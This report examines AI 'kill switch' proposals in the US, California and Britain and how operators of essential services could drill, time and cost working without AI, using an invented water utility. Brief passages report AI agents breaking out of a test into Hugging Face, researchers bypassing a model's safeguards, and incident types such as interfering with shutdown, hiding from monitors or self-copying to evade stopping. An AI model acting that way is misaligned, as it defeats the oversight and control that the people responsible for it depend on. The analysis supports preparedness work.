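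As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would update these definitions every year. The definitions cover the largest providers and leave out nearly every utility, hospital and factory that uses their models.

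Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. A company might have to slow the model down, restrict one of its capabilities, or suspend it. It might also have to move an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, as many developers did for themselves when they switched from Fable to Opus 4.8. Only this last measure concerns the fallback, and the Secretary need not adopt it. A provider also can't supply the technicians who would work a utility's pumps.

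The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A loss of control counts even if nobody has been hurt, so the Secretary could issue an order before any harm occurs.

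The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the sponsors' examples do not clearly meet it. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they set out for Hugging Face, although a court might well decide that they had left the test by the time they broke in. Fable fits the definition less well, because researchers bypassed its safeguards and the model then did as they asked. The Secretary might not have been able to use the new power in that case.

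A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so either penalty could exceed its daily revenue. The smaller penalty would affect the biggest providers much less because they earn far more.

The bill does not require drills or routine tests of the shutdown command. After a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the Secretary must verify this by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary could also investigate at any time, but the bill guarantees no check until after the first emergency. A company could therefore appear to comply for years even if its shutdown command had never worked.

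The bill would require a company under an order to tell its users, including operators, about the order and its likely effects "to the extent practicable" and as soon as practicable. It sets no minimum warning period, so a control room could find out from an error message, as Simon Willison did in June.

The bill went to a House committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

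Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Kennedy had expected little support from fellow Republicans. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," he told Fox News, in a report carried by WFMD as *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Senators on the left and right had proposed other AI bills, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but none was scheduled for a vote, according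 to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

### California comes back to an idea its governor vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers, before training a large model, to build in the ability to carry out a prompt full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year's bill, SB 53, was milder. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill became law, described its shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only". Developers would have to tell the public about their ability to shut down a model but would not have to keep that ability.

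Newsom changed course after the AI incidents of summer 2026. On 18 September he signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked for recommendations but did not itself require any company to build a switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) listed a mandatory emergency shutoff among the ideas that four outside experts would help the state consider.

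*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlines recommendations released on 18 November. Companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment.

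The governor's outline goes further than the federal bill by using the word "verified", because an independent tester would most obviously verify a shutdown protocol by watching somebody carry it out. But the outline doesn't say how often this should happen, and a protocol verified once would go out of date as the company changed its servers and staff. The outline also concerns the companies that build models, so it wouldn't give an operator's crew any more practice. None of it is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

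### Why the British government refused

In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposal to give the state a "last-resort power" to shut down dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere or somebody abroad developed another, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

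Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is concerned about AI, found the British parliament's rejection of an AI off switch understandable. He thinks the switch would be largely ineffective in practice because one country can't make it work without the cooperation of the providers and the wider infrastructure.

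This is a good argument about attacks from abroad, since a British order would not have stopped an agent running in a Virginia data centre from attacking a British hospital. It is weaker for AI systems that British organisations have chosen to install, because a utility in Leeds can disconnect its own pumps from an agent wherever the agent's model is running. The government could require such utilities to be able to do this without claiming that it can turn off AI in general.

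### Jobs in which the law requires practice

Airlines, nuclear plants and trading firms also depend on machines that people may have to stop or take over from. Their regulators require the equipment to work and set rules for the people. The table gives the main intervals in US rules for airline pilots and reactor staff, and in EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm.

| Who | Recent work required | How often somebody tests them | After a lapse |
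|---|---|---|---|
| Airline captains (US) | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within 90 days | A proficiency check every 12 months, with a second check or simulator course so that no more than six months pass without either | Three take-offs and landings under supervision, including an engine failure on take-off |
| Reactor control-room staff (US) | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | An operating test every year and a written examination within every two-year training cycle | At least 40 hours on shift under supervision |
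| Algorithmic trading firms (EU) | None | The firm tests its continuity arrangements every year | No individual licence to lose |

In a proficiency check, pilots have to demonstrate their skills to an examiner, who sits in the simulator or aircraft and sets problems such as an engine failure during take-off or an approach that the pilot has to abandon close to the ground. A captain who fails can't fly passengers until they pass. US airlines also have to train pilots to fly by hand in difficult conditions, such as when the airspeed readings are unreliable.

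The nuclear regulator tests crews as well as individuals. In the annual operating test, staff face simulated faults in a replica of their control room, and examiners check whether the crew complete the tasks critical to the plant's safety. Over the two-year training cycle, staff must also practise a list of procedures and emergencies, including a loss of the water that cools the reactor, and they must practise some of these every year. A good written score can't make up for a failed simulator test, which is appropriate because people who can describe the skill well may still perform it badly.

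Regulators set both groups of intervals by judgement and adjusted them over decades of accidents, rather than deriving them from experiments that compared different intervals. Keeping to them doesn't guarantee competence. Pilots who make three landings in 90 days practise controlling the aircraft by hand, but the airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had mostly kept that skill anyway.

To be useful to an organization that runs AI, the rules on recent work would need to count only the hours that staff worked with the AI switched off. Seven shifts a quarter in a reactor control room give staff 56 hours of running a reactor, which maintains much of their skill. But staff who spend their shifts watching an AI run a distillation column get no practice at adjusting the valves.

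The European trading rules are the closest match to an AI shutdown, because they deal with software that can do great damage in minutes. Under a 2017 regulation, a firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every market. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm's compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does, which removes much of the delay in finding a person with authority.

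The firm also needs a plan for keeping its business going after a failure. The plan must include staff training, a policy on when to use the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. These requirements would have covered both of Knight Capital's problems, which were halting the program and dealing with the positions it left behind. The firm must review and test the plan at least once a year.

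The trading rules still demand less of people than the nuclear ones. Firms test themselves, no outsider has to observe, and individual traders never have to show that they can use the kill function. A firm could pass every year with the same two experts present and never test what happens when both are away. The requirements for power companies fall in between, because NERC's standards require restoration drills and training but no individual examinations like those for reactor crews.

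Regulators can set exact tests for pilots and reactor staff because thousands of people do nearly the same job on similar machines, and good simulators exist. AI systems vary too much for a law to prescribe exact steps, but it could require each operator to show at set intervals that the staff on duty can isolate the system and maintain a minimum service. The EU could partly achieve this without amending the AI Act by issuing guidance that the "necessary competence" in Article 26 includes having recently carried out a stop.

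### The case for a mandate and the case against

The best argument for a shutdown law is that governments will intervene in an emergency whether or not they have a suitable legal power. The export order of June 2026 was aimed at foreigners but took two models away from everyone. A shutdown law could let officials ask for something narrower, such as suspending one account or one capability. It would also settle in advance who gives the order, so that officials don't spend time deciding this during an emergency.

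Supporters also make a commercial argument. The statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu argues that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know somebody can stop it. It quotes Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network as saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." This is plausible, though a switch could also encourage operators to hand over jobs that they can't do without the AI. The statement also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Most people would say yes to that question, and few would have been thinking about how a hospital would keep working after its AI was shut down.

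Critics doubt that a switch would work when it mattered. The British government's objection applies to models beyond a country's reach, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. But the June order, which removed both models in Britain too, weakens the general claim that a country can't turn AI off. The United States, unlike Britain, can turn off models that American companies run on their own or rented servers. A US mandate is therefore much more practical than a British one for the models most operators currently buy from American providers, but it is nearly useless against an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere.

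A government could also use the power wrongly, as Anthropic thought it had in June. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal, and the order would remain in force throughout. The company could go to a federal appeals court, and Congress would get a report, but neither would bring the model back that week. The bill gives no right of appeal to the operators that depend on the model. They should plan to manage without it for at least a week even if the government is wrong, and probably for three weeks, since Fable was unavailable for 19 days.

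A control that can turn off a model for every customer is attractive to attackers, who could use it to disrupt hundreds of services at once. The bill doesn't mention this danger. Requiring two people to approve a complete shutdown would reduce the risk but would also slow a legitimate one. One person's approval is probably enough for a single customer's account, where a mistake does less damage.

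Paul objected in the Senate that an open-ended rule could reach services that use AI, such as search engines and medical software. He asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" According to WFMD, he said the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

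Paul is right that a single rule for all advanced AI would be clumsy, and the House bill's size thresholds partly address this problem. His example also shows where a switch matters least, since a doctor can stop a prescription tool by closing the window. Patients are in more danger if the provider turns the tool off for every hospital at once and doctors have stopped checking for dangerous drug combinations themselves. A kill switch mandate on the provider makes such a shutdown more likely without preparing anyone for it. Lawmakers who want the authority to order a shutdown could reduce this harm by requiring operators of essential services to practise working without AI. Operators would need that practice even if every kill switch bill failed, because a fault, bankruptcy or cyberattack can also make a model unavailable.

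## What a test of shutdown readiness would measure and cost

An operator that agrees to practise working without its AI still has to decide how long to practise and what counts as a pass. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a demanding test. An institution should be able to run "for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week", and its leaders should have watched staff do it.

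### Seventy-two hours without AI

The post applies the idea to a chemical plant. Staff would switch the AI off, or limit it to giving advice, as soon as one of several triggers occurred. Some triggers are faults in the AI, such as corrupted sensor data or settings that swing back and forth. Others are physical, such as pressure close to the level that would trip the safety system. Staff could also act on a feeling that something was wrong, for instance because the AI's recommendations didn't match what they could see.

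Control-room staff could declare an AI emergency without waiting for specialists. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to halt the process. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. Under these rules, the staff at Yokkaichi would not have needed to make their phone call.

The plant would also set a target time for stabilizing the equipment under manual control. The post's example is 30 minutes, but the right figure depends on the process. Staff at Yokkaichi used to adjust their column about every 15 minutes, so a crew there could miss two adjustments and still meet a 30-minute target.

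Before putting the AI back in control, engineers would find the cause of the fault and check the data and the model. The AI would then only give advice for a time, while staff ran the plant and compared its suggestions with their own decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends separate targets for restoring a service and trust in the AI. The imaginary water utility might restart its pumps within an hour but keep the agent from controlling them for a month.

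The post doesn't explain why the test should last 72 hours. One practical advantage is that three days cover nine eight-hour shifts, so an operator can't pass by using only its best crew. But customers went without Claude Fable 5 for weeks, and the Ukrainian electricity companies worked by hand for months, so passing a 72-hour test wouldn't prove that staff could last through a long outage.

The post illustrates what a test might reveal with a hypothetical distillation column that has run with AI for three years. The crew switch the AI off and expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer. One junior employee has never run the column without the AI and knows the procedure only from training slides. Because the scenario is hypothetical, the delay is a prediction that a real plant could test.

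### Five things to measure

The post suggests tracking the time to safe manual control, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have done drills with the AI off. These are good measures, but an operator also needs to know whether the crew can respond without advance notice and whether the last test is out of date.

| Measurement | How to take it | What would make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
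| Time for each step | Start a clock at the first sign of the fault and record when each step ends | Starting with everyone already in the control room |
| Success on unannounced drills | Divide the drills passed at the first attempt by all the drills started | Leaving out drills that managers called off because they were going badly |
| Practised staff on each shift | Divide the people on tonight's rota who have recently done the procedure by everyone on the rota | Using an average for the whole company |
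| Age of the last full test | Count the days since a crew went all the way from alarm to fallback | Counting a test from before the last major software update |
| Quality of service with the AI off | Compare pressure, errors or waiting times with an agreed minimum | Testing only on a quiet day |

US nuclear plants already calculate something like the third measurement. They track the share of people in key emergency jobs who have taken part in a drill, an exercise or a real response in the past eight quarters (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 2020). NRC's *FAQ 20-02 R1* notes that plants typically schedule a drill when someone is about to exceed eight quarters since last taking part. The measure therefore gets people to practise, but two years is a long gap for a skill that fades within months.

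Because attendance doesn't prove good performance, NRC links this measure to another that tracks how well plants classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend ways to protect the public. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) also lists an indicator for the readiness of emergency facilities and equipment. An AI operator needs all three measures, because even skilled staff can't shut down a system if the equipment they need is broken.

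If 30 of a utility's 40 staff have practised a shutdown, the overall share is 75 per cent, but the other ten may all work nights. The operator should therefore calculate the share for each shift early enough to swap somebody in before it starts.

### Whether there is enough time

A crew can prevent serious harm only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ < *T*

Here *t*₁ to *t*₅ are the minutes staff take to notice the fault, decide to stop the AI, cut it off, confirm that it has stopped and get the fallback working. *T* is the time from the first sign of the fault until serious harm. Restarting the AI doesn't count towards the total because the service is safe by then.

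An operator has to work out *T* for its own equipment, because failures unfold at different speeds. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that AI failures could spread between networks in minutes, while a traditional industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. Some AI failures could spread that fast, but a bad pumping schedule may take all night to empty a reservoir. Industrial accidents can also escalate within minutes, as the one on Piper Alpha did.

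One successful drill doesn't show that a crew would usually finish in time. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers staff who must operate a reactor's equipment by hand during a fire. NRC calls an action feasible even if staff complete it in time on only one attempt in three, but reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate as conditions vary.

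Tasks also take longer in real emergencies than in drills. A panel of six experts considered a hypothetical set of tasks that took 24 minutes in a demonstration, and their estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They allowed for locked doors, failed radios and mistakes that people would have to correct. The panel concluded that the available time should be at least twice the demonstrated time. This advice was for a rule that the NRC later dropped, and some of the panel's reasons, such as smoke, won't apply to most AI faults. Doubling is still a sensible starting point for an operator with no data of its own.

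The panel assumed that the demonstration would be realistic, so NRC's guidance warns against choosing the most recently trained crew and letting them prepare. Staff should start as far from the equipment as they reasonably might be, and nobody should have another emergency job at the same time.

These conditions can change the result. When the imaginary utility's agent kept its pumps off, the technician reached the station about 55 minutes after 2:10 a.m. The crew would pass, because twice that time is 110 minutes and they had 150 before the higher streets lost pressure. If the technician had started half an hour further away, the time would have been 85 minutes, which doubles to 170, and the crew would fail.

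Setting the alarm to sound when the reservoir falls to 45 per cent instead of 35 would be cheaper for the utility than hiring a second technician. If the level drops 6 percentage points an hour, the earlier alarm would give the crew another 100 minutes. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) is a standard for keeping track of such time limits. An AI operator could manage with a one-page list, provided somebody updates it when the equipment changes.

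### The chance that everything works

Having enough time helps only if the people and equipment work. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all succeed is again the product of their separate chances. An operator can estimate some of these chances from drills and calculate others.

The chance that at least one person on shift can do a job is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *q* is the chance that any one person can do it and *n* is the number of people. With *q* at 0.4, two people give a 64 per cent chance. Practice that raises *q* to 0.8 brings this to 96 per cent, whereas adding a third unpractised person would bring it to only 78 per cent.

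Equipment that staff rarely use can break without anyone noticing. If faults appear at random, a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The share of time for which the equipment is secretly broken is therefore about

*U* ≈ *λT*ₜ ÷ 2

where *λ* is the number of faults a year and *T*ₜ is the number of years between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe this average as the fraction of the test interval for which a safety function is down. The formula works only when *U* is small and staff can repair a fault quickly once they find it. It also assumes that tests are much more frequent than real emergencies.

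The test has to exercise the part that might fail. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses an invented safety valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. With a full test every four years, the valve is out of action 3.2 per cent of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds a little over half of the faults, reduces this to 1.5 per cent. Even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 1.4 per cent, because they would never find the remaining faults.

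Engineers use the term proof test coverage for the share of dangerous faults that a test can find. People often overlook this factor, according to the Automation.com article *Safety*. A tabletop exercise can find almost none of the dangerous faults in equipment.

### Tabletops and live drills at the water utility

Every number in this example is invented. An imaginary utility has five crews and twelve pumping stations, with two technicians on call each night. It is choosing between one tabletop exercise a year and a live drill for each crew every quarter. Each live drill would cover two or three stations, so the crews would test all twelve every quarter.

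Any one technician has a 40 per cent chance of being able to run the pumps by hand with tabletops alone, and an 80 per cent chance with live drills. Each station's hand controls develop a fault once every ten years on average, so *λ* is 0.1. Without live drills, staff test these controls only during an overhaul every four years. The simple formula then gives a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault, but it is less accurate for chances this large, and the exact figure is about 18 per cent. With quarterly tests, the chance is just over 1 per cent.

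| What has to go right | Yearly tabletop | Quarterly live drills |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fault in time | 80% | 80% |
| The supervisor orders the stop | 95% | 95% |
| The crew cut every route and confirm it | 70% | 95% |
| A technician on call can run the pumps | 64% | 96% |
| The hand controls work | 82% | 99% |
| Everything goes right | 28% | 69% |

The tabletop exercise settles who may order a stop, so the supervisor does equally well under both plans. It improves the later steps much less. The weakest of these is finding a technician who can run the pumps, but even if every technician could, the chance of complete success would rise only from 28 to 44 per cent. The utility would have to improve several steps at once, as live drills do.

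Under the quarterly plan, noticing the fault becomes the weakest step. Crews know when these drills start, so the drills don't make them better at noticing. Even if more frequent practice made the technicians and the hand controls perfect, the result would rise only from 69 to 72 per cent. A reservoir alarm that raised the chance of noticing from 80 to 95 per cent would raise the result from 69 to 81 per cent. The same alarm would raise the tabletop plan's result only from 28 to 33 per cent, because a crew that notices the fault still has to be able to deal with it.

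The utility example is realistic in making noticing harder than acting. *SPAR-H*, a summary of a method for estimating human error at nuclear plants, gives starting error rates of 1 in 100 for working out what is wrong and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. Analysts then adjust these for stress, experience and the time available. The rates invented for the utility are much worse, partly because an agent's bad pumping schedule can look like a good one.

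### When failures come together

The calculation treats each step as separate, but a crew that takes an hour to notice a fault has an hour less for everything else. If the utility tested noticing on Monday and hand pumping on Thursday, the crew could do well on both and still run out of time in a real emergency. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* includes an adjustment for errors that depend on one another. An operator can avoid much of the problem by timing the whole response in one drill, from the first alarm to the fallback.

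Backup staff and equipment can also fail together, as the gas-fuelled generators in Texas did. If a software update makes the two technicians' instruction card wrong on one night in ten, neither can do the job on those nights, and the overall chance that at least one succeeds falls from 96 to 86 per cent. Adding technicians with the same card could not raise it above 90 per cent.

Safety engineers deal with shared faults in equipment by estimating *β*, the fraction of faults that disable both of two backups. If repairs are quick and only a test can reveal a fault, the formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) simplifies to

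*U*₂ ≈ (1 − *β*)²(*λT*ₜ)² ÷ 3 + *βλT*ₜ ÷ 2

where *U*₂ is the share of time for which both backups are broken. Suppose a pump has two separate hand controls, each with one fault every ten years, and staff test them once a year. If the controls never share a fault, both are broken about 0.3 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the faults affect both, for example because the same damp cabinet holds both sets of wires, the figure more than doubles to about 0.8 per cent. Moving one set of wires could then do more good than buying a third control.

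The utility would also struggle to find out whether its true success rate was 69 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a crew that passed all four of its drills in a year could still have a true success rate as low as 47 per cent. To show that the rate was at least 90 per cent, the utility would need 29 passes in a row, which would take one crew more than seven years, or all five crews together about a year and a half. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, raised the same problem when it warned that some proposed measures based on drills would produce too little data for percentage thresholds to be suitable.

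An operator can learn more from each drill by recording times and faults as well as whether the crew passed. A crew that finishes five minutes before the limit passes, but it needs help almost as much as one that finishes five minutes late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to regularly test their manual procedures for when AI agents fail, and to keep them up to date.

### What the drills would cost

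One reader of the 72-hour proposal asked for a cost-benefit analysis of an extra drill in different sectors. The reply was that the results would probably vary a lot by sector, which is true but too general for setting a budget. The utility can make its own estimate. The figures here are again invented, with staff time at £50 an hour.

| Yearly cost | Yearly tabletop | Quarterly live drills |
|---|---|---|
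| Staff taking part | £2,400 | £20,000 |
| Observers and reports | None | £5,000 |
| Dearer electricity while the agent is off | None | £4,000 |
| Keeping the hand controls in working order | None | £15,000 |
| Total | £2,400 | £44,000 |

The live drills cost £41,600 more and raise the chance of handling a dangerous fault by 41 percentage points. If an unhandled fault would cost £1 million, the drills pay for themselves when

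faults a year > £41,600 ÷ (0.41 × £1,000,000) ≈ 0.1

or about one dangerous fault every ten years. An operator that expects one every fifty years should choose something cheaper, unless a fault could do much more than £1 million of damage.

Drills can also cause accidents. The utility runs 20 drills a year, so if one drill in a thousand did £1 million of damage, the average cost would rise by £20,000 a year. The drills would then pay for themselves only if a fault occurred at least once every seven years or so. The NRC accepts that staff at a running reactor can't safely carry out some actions in a demonstration and may have to simulate them. For example, somebody might walk to a valve and put their hands on the wheel without turning it. This tests the route and the timing but not whether the wheel turns, so the plant has to check that during its next planned shutdown.

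Lost output can cost much more. If a factory loses £500,000 each time it halts production, four halts a year would cost £2 million, far more than the utility spends. The factory would do better to isolate only the AI and keep producing on its fallback. If it has no fallback, the cost of the drill is a good estimate of the cost of a real stop.

The 72-hour test could be the utility's most expensive item. Keeping one technician at each of the twelve stations for three days would take 864 technician-hours and cost £43,200, about as much as a year of quarterly drills. If simple level switches ran the pumps and two technicians drove between stations, the test would take 144 technician-hours and cost £7,200. A good fallback therefore reduces testing costs and also makes a real shutdown safer.

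Outside inspection adds to the cost. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allots 80 to 85 hours of inspectors' time, excluding plant staff's time, to the emergency exercise that each nuclear plant holds every two years. Inspecting 1,000 AI operators for as long and as often would take about 26 full-time inspectors, assuming that each works 1,600 hours a year. A large country could afford that, but the inspectors would need to understand both AI and the services they were inspecting.

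A regulator could save time by looking at drill results first. A report for the NRC on emergency preparedness around nuclear plants proposes that regulators examine plans and training only where local authorities can't show that they perform adequately in drills. The NRC already uses performance thresholds to decide how closely to supervise a reactor. With similar rules for AI, a utility whose crews did well would spend less time on paperwork, though inspectors would still have to attend some drills to check that they were realistic.

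The cost of keeping older tools is harder to estimate because it grows as the rest of the service changes. A spare control program needs licences, security updates and somebody who understands it. *Idea*, a blog post proposing "safe fallback" regulations, suggests that AI developers pay the initial cost of creating and testing backup systems. It compares this to the rule that hospitals must have backup power, but hospitals usually buy their own generators. Splitting the cost would make more sense, because a provider can keep an older model ready for thousands of customers at once, while only the utility can maintain its pumps and train its technicians.

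### Would safer models be a better use of the money?

Drills at one utility protect only that utility's customers, while a model that never misbehaved would prevent harm wherever it was used, including at operators that never hold a drill. Drills would also do little against an AI system that could copy itself to other computers and evade attempts to stop it. Research on safer models is probably a much better investment against that danger than drills are.

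But the utility can't redesign its provider's model for £41,600 a year, and a legal order, a cyberattack or a broken sensor could make even a safer model unavailable or untrustworthy. *Idea* was partly a response to an incident in which GPT-4 began producing nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it.

Suppose the utility expects one dangerous fault every five years, and the model causes half of these faults. A perfect model would reduce the rate to one every ten years, and the quarterly drills would still roughly break even. Crews would also get less practice from real faults, so they would depend more on the drills. If the model caused nearly all the faults, the argument for spending on safer models would be much stronger.

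Governments and charities can fund either, so they have to choose. They might get the most from drills by funding what operators can share, such as simulators, template procedures and published results, and leaving each operator to pay for its own staff time.

### Where a full test would be excessive

Many AI systems need far less than a 72-hour test. *Idea* gives the example of students who use ChatGPT as a tutor and would not be greatly harmed if it disappeared for a while. The right test depends on how soon harm would begin and what would keep the service going.

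| What the AI does | A reasonable test |
|---|---|
| Drafts letters or answers routine questions | Turn it off once a year and check that staff know what to do |
| Gives advice that staff can check, such as a demand forecast | Work an ordinary shift without it every few months |
| Controls equipment that has a working automatic fallback | Isolate it every quarter, including one unannounced drill a year at night |
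| Runs an essential service that staff would have to take over by hand | Take all five measurements, drill every crew each quarter and complete a 72-hour test before relying on the AI |

These intervals are judgements that an operator should revise after its first few drills. What depends on the AI matters more than the size of the operator. A small clinic whose software sets drug doses may need stricter tests than a large insurer whose software sorts letters. The clinic could share a simulator and an observer with its neighbours.

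The job may also change after the operator has chosen a test. While an AI only gives advice, as the one at Yokkaichi did at first, staff still do the work every day, so the operator can record their performance cheaply. If it waits a few years to do so, it may have no good record of the standard its crews need to match.
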